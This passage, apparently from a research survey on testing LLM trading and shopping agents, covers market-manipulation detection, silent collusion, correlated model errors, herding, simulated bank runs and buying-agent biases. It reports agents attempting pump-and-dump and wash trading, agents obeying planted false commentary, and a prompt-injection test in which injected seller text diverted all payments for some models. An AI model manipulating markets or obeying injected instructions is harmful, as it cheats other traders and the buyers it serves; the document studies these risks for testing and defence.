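Across the four runs with the safeguard, the judge linked 2,878 of 5,435 requests to some kind of misconduct and blocked 17.5% of those. The table lists the judge's block rates for five patterns and the evidence Li and colleagues require before applying each label to a sequence.

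| Pattern | What the records must show together | Requests the judge linked to it | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | Control of the asset, promotion, another trader's position, and an exit or attempted exit | 452 | 45.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | A plan, and matching actions by more than one agent | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading (fake activity) | Repeated trades between linked accounts that pass on no real risk | 745 | 4.0% |
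| Spoofing (fake orders) | An order not meant to trade, a reaction to it, then cancellation | 41 | 0% |
| Front-running | Advance knowledge of someone's trade, an earlier position, and that trade | 14 | 0% |

The percentages do not measure accuracy, because the judge also supplied the labels. The judge had less information than a good detector would, since it saw the requesting agent's recent messages but not its inbox or the other agents' messages. The low share for coordination is consistent with the judge seeing only one side of each conversation.

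The safeguard may still have helped. In the two runs with rising prices and no safeguard, GoldenWhale's portfolio gained an average of 46.6%, while the agent acting as market maker lost 25.0%. With the safeguard, GoldenWhale gained 6.8% and the market maker gained 8.7%. Two runs per condition are too few to show that the safeguard caused the difference, and the scores come from different moments within a round, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the experiment with more runs.

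### What a detector should record

Li and colleagues could not prove that the request in round 53 emptied GoldenWhale's account, because their saved logs had no identifier that joined a request to a change in balance. The logs also omitted the full details of each request, the exchange's response and confirmation that messages arrived. A tester who wants to detect manipulation should therefore keep:

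- every request in full, including blocked and cancelled ones, with one identifier that follows it to the trade and the balance
- every public and private message, with its sender, recipient, time and proof of delivery
- each agent's holdings before and after its turn
- who created or controls each asset, and which accounts belong together.

The detector should also keep a record of blocked requests, so that it can assess a sixth attempt to sell together with the first five. It should not presume guilt from that record, because someone who sells after recommending a share may have changed their mind. The labels above therefore require several records that are consistent with each other.

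These records would reveal little about the silent collusion that Dou and colleagues studied, because the agents exchange no messages and each modest order is lawful and unremarkable. To detect this collusion, a tester needs to compare each agent's order with the one it would have placed under competition, which depends on what the agent knew when it traded. A tester can get this information from a simulation, but an exchange normally sees only the orders.

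### Hall's warning and the objections

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed these risks in a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Hall had already said in 2024 that algorithms trained to analyse the flow of orders could learn to amplify shocks. In October 2025, however, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as the reporter Commons noted in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That assessment is compatible with the warnings because it concerned what agents were already doing rather than what they could do.

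Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a reasonable point about blame, and existing enforcement looks for communication or intent, but it is less convincing about harm, because other traders get the same worse prices either way. Brown's criticism is stronger against the timid programs, which neither monitor nor punish one another. Their behavior would be better described as a shared learning error that happens to be profitable.

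The simplicity of the learners is a more serious problem. Dou and colleagues used a few speculators, gave them very little information about the market, and had them all run the same algorithm with the same settings. Their March draft calls the work a proof of concept and says that identical algorithms help both routes but are not necessary. They accept that a more advanced algorithm could disrupt the timid route, but expect speculators to avoid one because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. That seems to overestimate trading firms' restraint. A firm that upgrades first keeps the extra profit until the others catch up, and it may not know that its own trading is profitable because its rivals trade timidly.

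Goldstein argues that experiments on AI carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because AI agents don't distinguish an experiment from a real market. This is true of Q-learning programs but doubtful for LLM agents, some of which have recognised that they were in a simulation. Even when agents can't distinguish the two, that doesn't make the simulated market more realistic. The experiments also don't show that LLM traders would learn price triggers from profits, as the Q-learning programs did.

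No one has established a case of AI trading agents colluding in a live market. In November 2023, Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* reported no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets. The March draft cites a remark by Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark does not document a specific case. The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Even if they saw prices respond slowly to news, they could not tell whether learning programs were responsible.

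## Testing whether agents make the same mistakes at the same time

Trading agents can also move a market together by accident and lose money doing it. Suppose a hundred agents misread a company's results. If half of them are too optimistic and half too pessimistic, their orders roughly cancel out and the price barely moves. If all hundred are too optimistic, the price rises too far and everyone who buys at that price overpays. A tester therefore has to measure how much agents' errors coincide as well as how large they are.

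### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. For simplicity, assume their errors average zero, each error has the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, all the errors are identical.

Squaring the average error produces N² products of two errors, divided by N². In N of these products, an agent's error multiplies itself, which gives σ² on average. In the other N(N − 1), the errors come from two different agents, which gives ρσ². Therefore:

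variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from mistakes particular to each agent, and it shrinks as agents join. The term ρσ² comes from mistakes the agents share. It doesn't contain N, so adding agents can't bring the total below ρσ².

In their MIT study, Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single LLM and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The last column below is 0.021 divided by the variance of the average, which gives the number of independent models that would do equally well.

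| Number of models | Variance if errors were independent | Variance with the measured correlation | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.010 | 2.1 |

Ten models reduce error slightly less than two independent ones would, and adding ninety more makes almost no difference. However many models are used, the typical error (the square root of the variance) never falls by more than about 31%.

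### More capable models behaved more alike

To get these figures, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The team averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and removed the part of its orders explained by the gap between price and value. It then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

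Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability matched more closely. Capability and sharing a provider together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs matched, depending on the test. Sharing a provider had no significant effect on its own. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

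The experiment provides too little evidence for that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and the sample may have been too small to show an effect of the provider. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the trend may not continue among the strongest current models.

The remainders are not necessarily mistakes either, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. If every model sensibly buys a little more when analysts are optimistic, that shared response counts towards the correlation. Capable models might match more closely partly because they use this information more consistently. A tester could check this by also removing the effects of the trend, volatility and analysts' views. Averaging five answers also raises the correlation by removing much of the randomness in a single decision, so individual orders probably match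 less closely than the averaged ones in the table.

Errors are easier to identify on questions with known answers. Suppose two agents each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market where agents bet on the right answers to questions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy. Accuracy was about the same in markets of 5 to 40 agents.

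Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to a stage of training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. They compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one, and accuracy also rose. A developer who tests one copy would see only the improvement in accuracy.

Mixing models did help in this experiment. Errors from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. However, most of the models were small, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar text might be expected to share.

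The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with models from different families, whereas Ross and colleagues compared only different models. Replacing some copies with another company's model probably reduces shared errors, but the errors remain substantially correlated, and neither study gives a good reason to expect that adding models from more companies would remove that correlation.

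### Sound information and false commentary

Correlated orders can be useful if the agents are right. In the MIT market described earlier, where each LLM agent saw a roughly accurate estimate of the share's value, the price followed that value more closely as LLM agents replaced random traders. This held for all three models that Ross and colleagues tested, with five runs per condition.

The models differed mainly in how much they ordered in response to mispricing. With only LLM agents in the market, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.5 units for each point of mispricing and left an average error of 1.33 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 1.15 units and left an average error of 2.10 points. Larger orders would not help in a thin market, where they can make prices overshoot.

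In a second experiment, each agent also read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Suppose the displayed estimate is correct at £120 and the share trades at £100. An agent that believes the estimate is 25% too high values the share at £96, so it sells when it should buy.

In markets with only LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of random traders. Gemini 2.0 Flash traded in the right direction 68% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, all three always traded the right way.

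This effect is large enough to be convincing even with only three runs per condition, but its cause is less clear. The comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents follow instructions. Every agent also read the same comments, which would have produced matching errors even among models with nothing else in common. The experiment therefore shows that shared false information is dangerous, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that more capable models make a market riskier.

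Two reruns would help separate these explanations. One would keep the false claim about value but drop the instruction to act on it. The other would tell half the agents that the estimate is too high and half that it is too low. If individual agents still trade badly in the second rerun but the market price stays close to the true value, the damage in the original experiment came from agents erring in the same direction.

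### LLM agents that ignore the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), reports more encouraging results for stability. It repeats a 2009 experiment on herding, with LLM agents in place of the original 32 financial professionals.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. One trader at a time may buy or sell, the others see what happened, and the price adjusts. A trader is using its own information if it buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one, and is herding if it buys on either signal because others have been buying.

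| | LLM agents | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal, when everyone knew there was news | 61% | 46% |
| Followed their own signal, when others could not be sure there was news | 97% | 51% |
| Traded the same way whatever their signal | 0–9% | about 20% |

When LLM agents did ignore their signal, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could therefore mean fewer price bubbles.

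The agents' written explanations are less reassuring, because in nearly two thirds of them the agents valued the asset from their own signal alone and ignored what earlier trades revealed. Suppose the first two traders buy, which raises the price from 50 to 84.48. A third trader who takes both trades and its own signal into account should value the asset at 92.70 if the signal is good, and buy, or at 70 if the signal is bad, and sell. An agent that ignores the earlier trades values the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Both values are below the price, so it sells in either case, as does every other agent that reasons this way.

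Hansen and Lee produced an even more uniform error in another variation by using red for the good signal and green for the bad one, which they explained in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A market full of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents would have moved in the wrong direction without any of them copying another.

The agents' independence also depended on their instructions. In the version where others could not be sure there was news, Hansen and Lee told agents when following the crowd would be profitable. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, and the agents herded in 47%. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Higher earnings would also give a trading firm an incentive to change its agents' instructions. All four models in the study are now well over a year old,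 so the reluctance to herd and the mistakes need retesting on newer models.

### Why low herding and high correlation can both hold

Herding means copying others' actions, but agents can act alike, and so be correlated, without observing each other. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, each agent received its own signal, so agents that followed their signals often traded in different directions. Ross and colleagues, by contrast, gave every model the same scenario. If Hansen and Lee's agents had all received the same signal, following it 97% of the time would have made them trade almost in unison, and 30% of the time they would all have been misled.

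A tester can separate the causes by running the same market four ways.

| Information given to agents | Agents cannot see others' trades | Agents can see others' trades |
|---|---|---|
| A different signal for each agent | Shows how alike the models act on their own | Adds responses to other agents |
| The same text for all agents | Adds the effect of shared information | Combines all three causes |

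Moving from the left column to the right shows how much the agents respond to one another, and moving down shows the effect of giving them the same information. In the left column, the tester must also hide the current price, because agents could infer from a rising price that others are buying.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) shows how agents can crowd onto the same side without seeing one another's choices. It uses the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose side A or side B at the same time and those on the less popular side win. Suppose some of 100 players use a stronger model. Ordinary players choose A 60% of the time, and those with the stronger model exploit this by choosing B 80% of the time. With 10 strong players, about 56 of the 100 choose A, so B wins and the strong players usually win. With 25, the sides are about even. With 40, about 56 players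 choose B, and the strong players usually lose because too many players are using the same model.

In a pilot with 11 agents, a single agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small, uncertain advantage over ten running the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the others. Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice, but few choices followed the number and the advantage did not return. The pilot is small and covers one pair of models. A rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the Pro agents may have been following a shared habit rather than a shared insight.

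Other experiments do find that LLM agents respond to one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents chose items from a catalogue after seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. The study repeated this in several separate "worlds" and compared the results with those of agents that chose independently. The same design would be useful for studying markets. If the same shares become popular in every world, the models probably share a preference, but if the popular shares differ between worlds, agents are probably amplifying whatever the first few happened to choose.

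Ren and colleagues survey further evidence, which is mixed. In the simulated market TwinMarket, with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread and led to bubbles. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings in their prompts. If many agents read the same analyst, this copying would move the market in the same way as herding, though it is not herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

None of the studies in the survey applies a market-wide herding measure to live agents. The best-known measure compares the proportion of a group's trades in one stock that are purchases with the proportion across all stocks. If purchases make up 80% of agents' trades in one stock but 50% of their trades overall, the excess is 30 percentage points, from which the researcher subtracts the excess expected by chance. Researchers cannot tell from this measure whether agents copied each other or read the same news,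 so they have to combine it with controlled experiments such as those Project Logos plans.

### Bank runs among LLM depositors

Agents can also fail together when each acts for a sensible reason. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can repay a few customers at any time but not all of them at once. A depositor who expects many others to withdraw should withdraw too, even from a sound bank.

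*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested whether agents make the same mistakes at the same time, using 15 LLM depositors in a bank over 12 rounds. The bank starts with 15 units of deposits, 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. For each unit deposited, a depositor gets 1 unit back by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying to the end if the bank survives. Each unit of long-term assets pays 1.131 at the end, but 0.85 if the bank sells it early.

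With these figures, if every deposit is 1 unit, the bank survives eight withdrawals and fails at the ninth. If nobody withdraws early, its cash and assets will be worth 18.17 at the end and it will owe 16.71, which leaves a cushion of 1.46. Paying the first withdrawals from cash raises the cushion to 1.59, because the bank no longer owes interest on those deposits. Once the cash runs out, the bank has to sell assets. For each unit it pays out, it then loses assets that would have been worth 1.33 and removes a debt of 1.114, so the cushion shrinks by about 0.22.

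If nine depositors leave, the bank fails and the other six receive about 0.82 each. If the bank survives, those who stay receive 1.114 each, while leaving pays 1 either way. On these numbers, a depositor that cares only about its average payoff should withdraw if it thinks the chance of failure is above roughly 40%.

The bank failed in 77% of runs, although no agent had instructions to cause trouble. Every depositor in a run used the same model, and the bank failed in all five runs with four of the seven models. Fu and colleagues also ran a test with a borrower whose eight lenders could renew their loans or demand repayment, and the borrower failed in 83% of runs. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the bank survived every run but the borrower survived none, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other.

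They then tried three ways for agents to commit to staying. The simulation enforced the commitments, so an agent could not promise to stay and then immediately leave.

| Arrangement | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% |
| The bank or borrower offers payment for a binding promise to stay | 54% | 51% |
| The bank or borrower asks for an unpaid promise, which agents can end with notice | 71% | 63% |
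| Depositors or lenders form their own group, whose members promise to stay | 74% | 57% |

Paying agents to stay worked least well, partly because the promised payments added to what the bank owed. The two unpaid arrangements differed by only one run out of 35 for the bank and two for the borrower, which is too little to choose between them. Results also varied by model. Depositor groups saved the bank in every run with five of the models, but in only one of ten runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

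Timing seems to matter. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed no more than 10%. This doesn't prove that early commitments caused the difference, because calm agents may be more likely both to commit early and to stay anyway. A tester could check this by assigning some agents to commit in round 1 and others in round 4.

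Fu and colleagues chose a bank close to failure, and their prompt reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may signal risk. Both choices could make bank runs more likely. They later tested a stronger bank, which by the same arithmetic could survive 11 withdrawals. It still failed in 17 of 20 trials, so the first bank's weakness does not fully explain the bank runs.

The way agents answered may matter more. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and software randomly decided, using that probability, whether the agent left. An agent that reports 10% every round has a 72% chance of leaving within 12 rounds, so if all 15 depositors did this, about 11 would leave on average. Average reported probabilities rose towards 53% when there was no way to commit, so agents did become alarmed, but withdrawals drawn from small early probabilities could have started the alarm. Rerunning the test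 with a plain choice between staying and leaving would settle whether they did. Fu and colleagues also did not run the same test on people, so the failure rates cannot show that LLM agents are more prone to runs than human depositors.

Panic can also spread between banks. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Ruaño and Rajan (2026) used LLMs to simulate depositors at versions of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, two US banks that failed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank always failed because the simulation scripted its decline. First Republic survived when there were no social links between the two banks' depositors. With weak links, it lost 20–25% of its deposits but often stabilised. With strong links, it took at most six rounds for withdrawals to reach 35%, the point at which the simulation closes the bank.

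Research published by the European Central Bank suggests that the type of agent also matters. In a similar problem, where investors can withdraw their money from a fund, Q-learning programs all rushed to withdraw and made themselves worse off. LLM agents formed differing beliefs about what would happen, which made the outcome harder to predict. Different beliefs can prevent agents from all withdrawing at once, but they also make it harder for agents to coordinate on staying invested.

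### When risk rules sell at the same time

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value, according to Ross and colleagues, and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official US investigation gave a large role to one fund's automated sale and to other traders withdrawing from the market, though Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of programs with similar rules failing together. The crash of October 1987 is a closer precedent for shared errors, because $60–90 billion of shares were under "portfolio insurance", which protected investors by selling as prices fell.

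Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses a simulation to test whether AI wealth managers could recreate that pattern. Each client has an agent that follows fixed rules to form views on 20 large US shares, adjust the client's portfolio, check its risk and trade. Kohli set how similar the agents' views are using data on real LLMs, including the correlation of 0.48 from the MIT study.

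In the simulation, 40% of the variation in an agent's views is personal to the client and the rest comes from the model. One provider has 80.5% of users, its actual share of chatbot use in September 2026. Under these assumptions, millions of clients hold views as varied as those of about 2.0 independent investors. Even with countless equally sized providers, that figure would rise only to 3.5.

The simulated market-wide crashes were no worse when one provider dominated, despite such uniform views. Most views are about which share will do better, so agents that prefer company A to company B sell B and buy A. This crowds them into the same shares but takes little money out of the market as a whole. Large falls across the market came mainly from automatic risk rules, which sell everything at once.

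Half of the agents use a volatility target, which reduces a client's holdings when prices swing more sharply. About 30% use a loss limit, which halves the client's holdings after the portfolio falls 15% in value. Either rule can protect a single client, but each sale can trigger others, as happened among the twenty investors.

Kohli measured the severity of crashes by the minimum fall caused by the agents alone in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, this figure was 1.4%. The next table shows how different remedies changed it.

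| Remedy | Change in the severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | up to +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% |
| Limiting agents' daily trading after heavy buying or selling | −27% to −59% |
| Slower trading, different settings and a medium limit together | −63% |

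The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Its trading limit, which is similar to the circuit breakers that exchanges use, applied on only 0.7% of days. The strictest limit, used alone, applied on 54% of days, which would interfere with much ordinary trading.

The best remedy depends on the rule. When every agent used a volatility target, giving agents different settings reduced the severe falls by 65%, and slower trading reduced them by 19%. All the agents observe the same market turbulence, so delaying their trades does less than making them respond at different levels of it, which is like moving the twenty investors' selling thresholds further apart. When every agent used a loss limit, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. Clients already reach a 15% loss at different times because they hold different proportions of shares. Halving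 a portfolio is a large trade, though, and spreading it out gives the market time to absorb it.

Using more model providers protects against a fault in one of them. When Kohli made a single provider's views falsely pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the same false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3% however clients were divided. The combined remedies reduced this fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

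In these results, shared views do not cause market-wide selling when they are mainly about one share against another. But if many agents become pessimistic about shares in general, their views lower the whole market, as happened in the false-news test. A rule-based simulation cannot show whether LLM advisers would do this in a real crisis.

Kohli also replayed past market falls with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents deepened the market's 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. The combined remedies reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points, but with three runs the margin of error was larger than that figure. In the slower fall of 2008, the market's lowest point was 1.5 points higher with the agents than without them, because they sold early and had begun to buy again.

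The simulation leaves out investors who might buy when agents sell, or sell first because they expect the agents to follow. Kohli had no data on how real AI wealth managers trade, so the number of clients using each risk rule is an assumption, and the size of the falls depends on that number.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a different policy conclusion. They argue mathematically that the risk from a shared model does not disappear as more agents join, and they conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one model before something goes wrong. Their numbers are illustrative. Lee also co-wrote the herding study. The two positions are compatible because a shared model can fail everywhere at once even if its agents never copy one another.

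There is a strong argument for using more providers to guard against a fault in one popular model, and Kohli's test of a single faulty provider supports it. But changing the provider does little when risk rules all respond to the same falling price. Nagaraj and Lee also raise the possibility, which nobody has tested, that agents defer to one another more when markets are under stress. A test could run the same LLM agents through calm and falling markets, with and without letting them see one another's trades. If seeing those trades changes their decisions much more in the falling market, measurements from calm periods will understate the danger. Researchers could then put the rates measured under stress into Wang and Saxena's simulation, which found how many agents it takes for matching decisions to cause a crash.

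## Measuring how buying agents treat competing sellers

A habit shared by many buying agents can also determine which sellers stay in business. If most agents accept the first offer they receive, a shop with low prices but slow software loses customers, who then unknowingly pay more elsewhere. A tester therefore needs to know whether a seller's sales depend on what it offers or on things that should not matter, such as its position on the page, its reply speed and the wording of its listing.

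### Changing one feature at a time

The product at the top of a page may sell best because of its position or because the platform ranks good products first, and sales figures alone don't show which. To find out, the tester randomly varies one feature, such as position, and keeps everything else the same, including quality and price.

Suppose an agent chooses between two hotels 200 times. It picks hotel A in 80 of the 100 trials that list A first, and in 40 of the 100 that list A second. If position had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal, so the gap of 40 percentage points measures the effect of position. The average of 60% reflects how the agent rates hotel A against its rival. With longer lists, the tester can rotate the items so that each appears once in every position, as Song, Park and colleagues did in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026).

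The tester also has to decide whose loss to measure. If two offers are identical and an agent always takes the first, the buyer loses nothing, but the second seller loses every sale. To measure the buyer's loss, the tester can make the second offer better by a known amount and increase that amount until the agent starts to choose it.

### A marketplace with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which LLM agents represent both customers and businesses. A purchase goes through four steps:

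1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of businesses with short descriptions.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or parking.
3. A business's agent replies and can send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The main experiments used 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses. One market had Mexican restaurants and the other had building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models, with five runs per condition.

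Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare, which is the total over all purchases of

value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the wanted items. If those items cost $20 on average, the value is $40, and a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22. A customer who asked for outdoor seating and pays $15 at a restaurant without it loses $15, because fit is 0.

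With an ordinary search function, the commercial models did better than a baseline that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without checking whether it had the extras. When agents instead started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so it might do better at a normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its outcomes also got worse.

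Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists talk to more businesses that don't suit the customer, receive poor proposals early and accept them. A tester could check this by rerunning the 100-result condition and holding back every proposal until all the businesses have replied. If welfare recovers, the cause is early acceptance rather than the length of the list.

### The advantage of replying first

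The same study compared the effects of search position and the order in which proposals arrived. When identical businesses differed only in their position in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last of three in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. Arrival order mattered far more than search position. The table shows rates from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's summary of the research.

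| Model | Accepted the first proposal | Accepted the second | Accepted the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, but the numbers only compare first proposals with later ones. Comparing speed with quality would require the slower business to make an offer that was better by a known amount. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. In a sample that small, a proposal with an 18% chance of winning each time would still win none about one time in 20. For GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the first proposal won 60% of the time and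 the third won 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5.

The direction of the effect is much less doubtful, since every model that completed purchases showed it. The models also treated search positions evenly, which hints at the cause. They seem able to compare options they see together, but they pay before the other proposals arrive.

A small example shows what this does to competition. Two hotels offer equivalent rooms, which cost each of them £100 to provide. Hotel A asks £150 and replies in one second, and hotel B asks £130 and replies in five seconds. Of 100 travellers' agents, 90 accept the first proposal and 10 wait and take the cheaper one. Hotel B sells 10 rooms, and the travellers pay £148 on average, although all of them could have paid £130. A signed mandate with a limit of £150 does not prevent this, because both offers satisfy it.

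| What hotel B does | Rooms sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | £300 |
| Cuts its price to £120 | 10 | £200 |
| Replies before hotel A | 100 | £3,000 |
| Replies before hotel A and raises its price to £149 | 100 | £4,900 |

Cutting the price loses hotel B money because 90 of the agents never read its offer. Faster software multiplies its profit by ten and lets it charge almost as much as its rival. In the last row, travellers pay £149, slightly more than when hotel B was slow.

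### False claims and prompt injection

Businesses in the simulated market could also use dishonest descriptions to try to win customers. Bansal and colleagues tested false credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger form of prompt injection.

| Model | False or frightening claims | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
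| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger form diverted some restaurant payments |
| GPT-4o | Some payments moved to the dishonest business | All payments moved |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | False credentials and popularity attracted more payments | All payments moved |

The remaining model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to be judged. The GPT-4.1 entry is based on the paper, but according to a chart caption in Microsoft's summary, that model is significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A buyer who relied on either document should rerun the test.

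All of these models are more than a year old, and resistance to one set of fixed attacks is weak evidence of resistance to others, especially the adaptive kind that Wang and Saxena described.

### Position, labels and ratings on a shopping page

Page layout and labels also influence agents that shop on websites. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop that pairs an agent with a page of products. The software shuffles the products' positions, varies their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adds labels at random, so a label gives no information about the product it is attached to.

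The researchers then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score. In their statistical model, the chance of a sale is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the products on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a sale by about 2.89. If a product started with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, the label raises its odds to 2.89 to 9, or a 24.3% chance. The table shows how other changes would affect a product that started at 10%.

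| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Agents also preferred cheaper products, and their sensitivity to price was broadly similar to that of human shoppers. A tester can therefore express a bias as the price increase it would offset. Moving a product from the second row of the page to the first offset an increase of roughly 100% with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" label offset increases of 92%, 65% and 138% respectively. On a real site, such a label may partly reflect quality, so an agent can reasonably give it some weight, but it is hard to see why it should justify paying more than twice the price.

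The best position differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Placing it in the top left corner gave half that increase. In a plain text list, the best position was first for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and third for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the bias does not come only from how agents read a page image.

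The wording of product descriptions mattered less consistently. A second LLM rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests, but in one test it raised the product's market share by 23.6 percentage points.

### What newer models do

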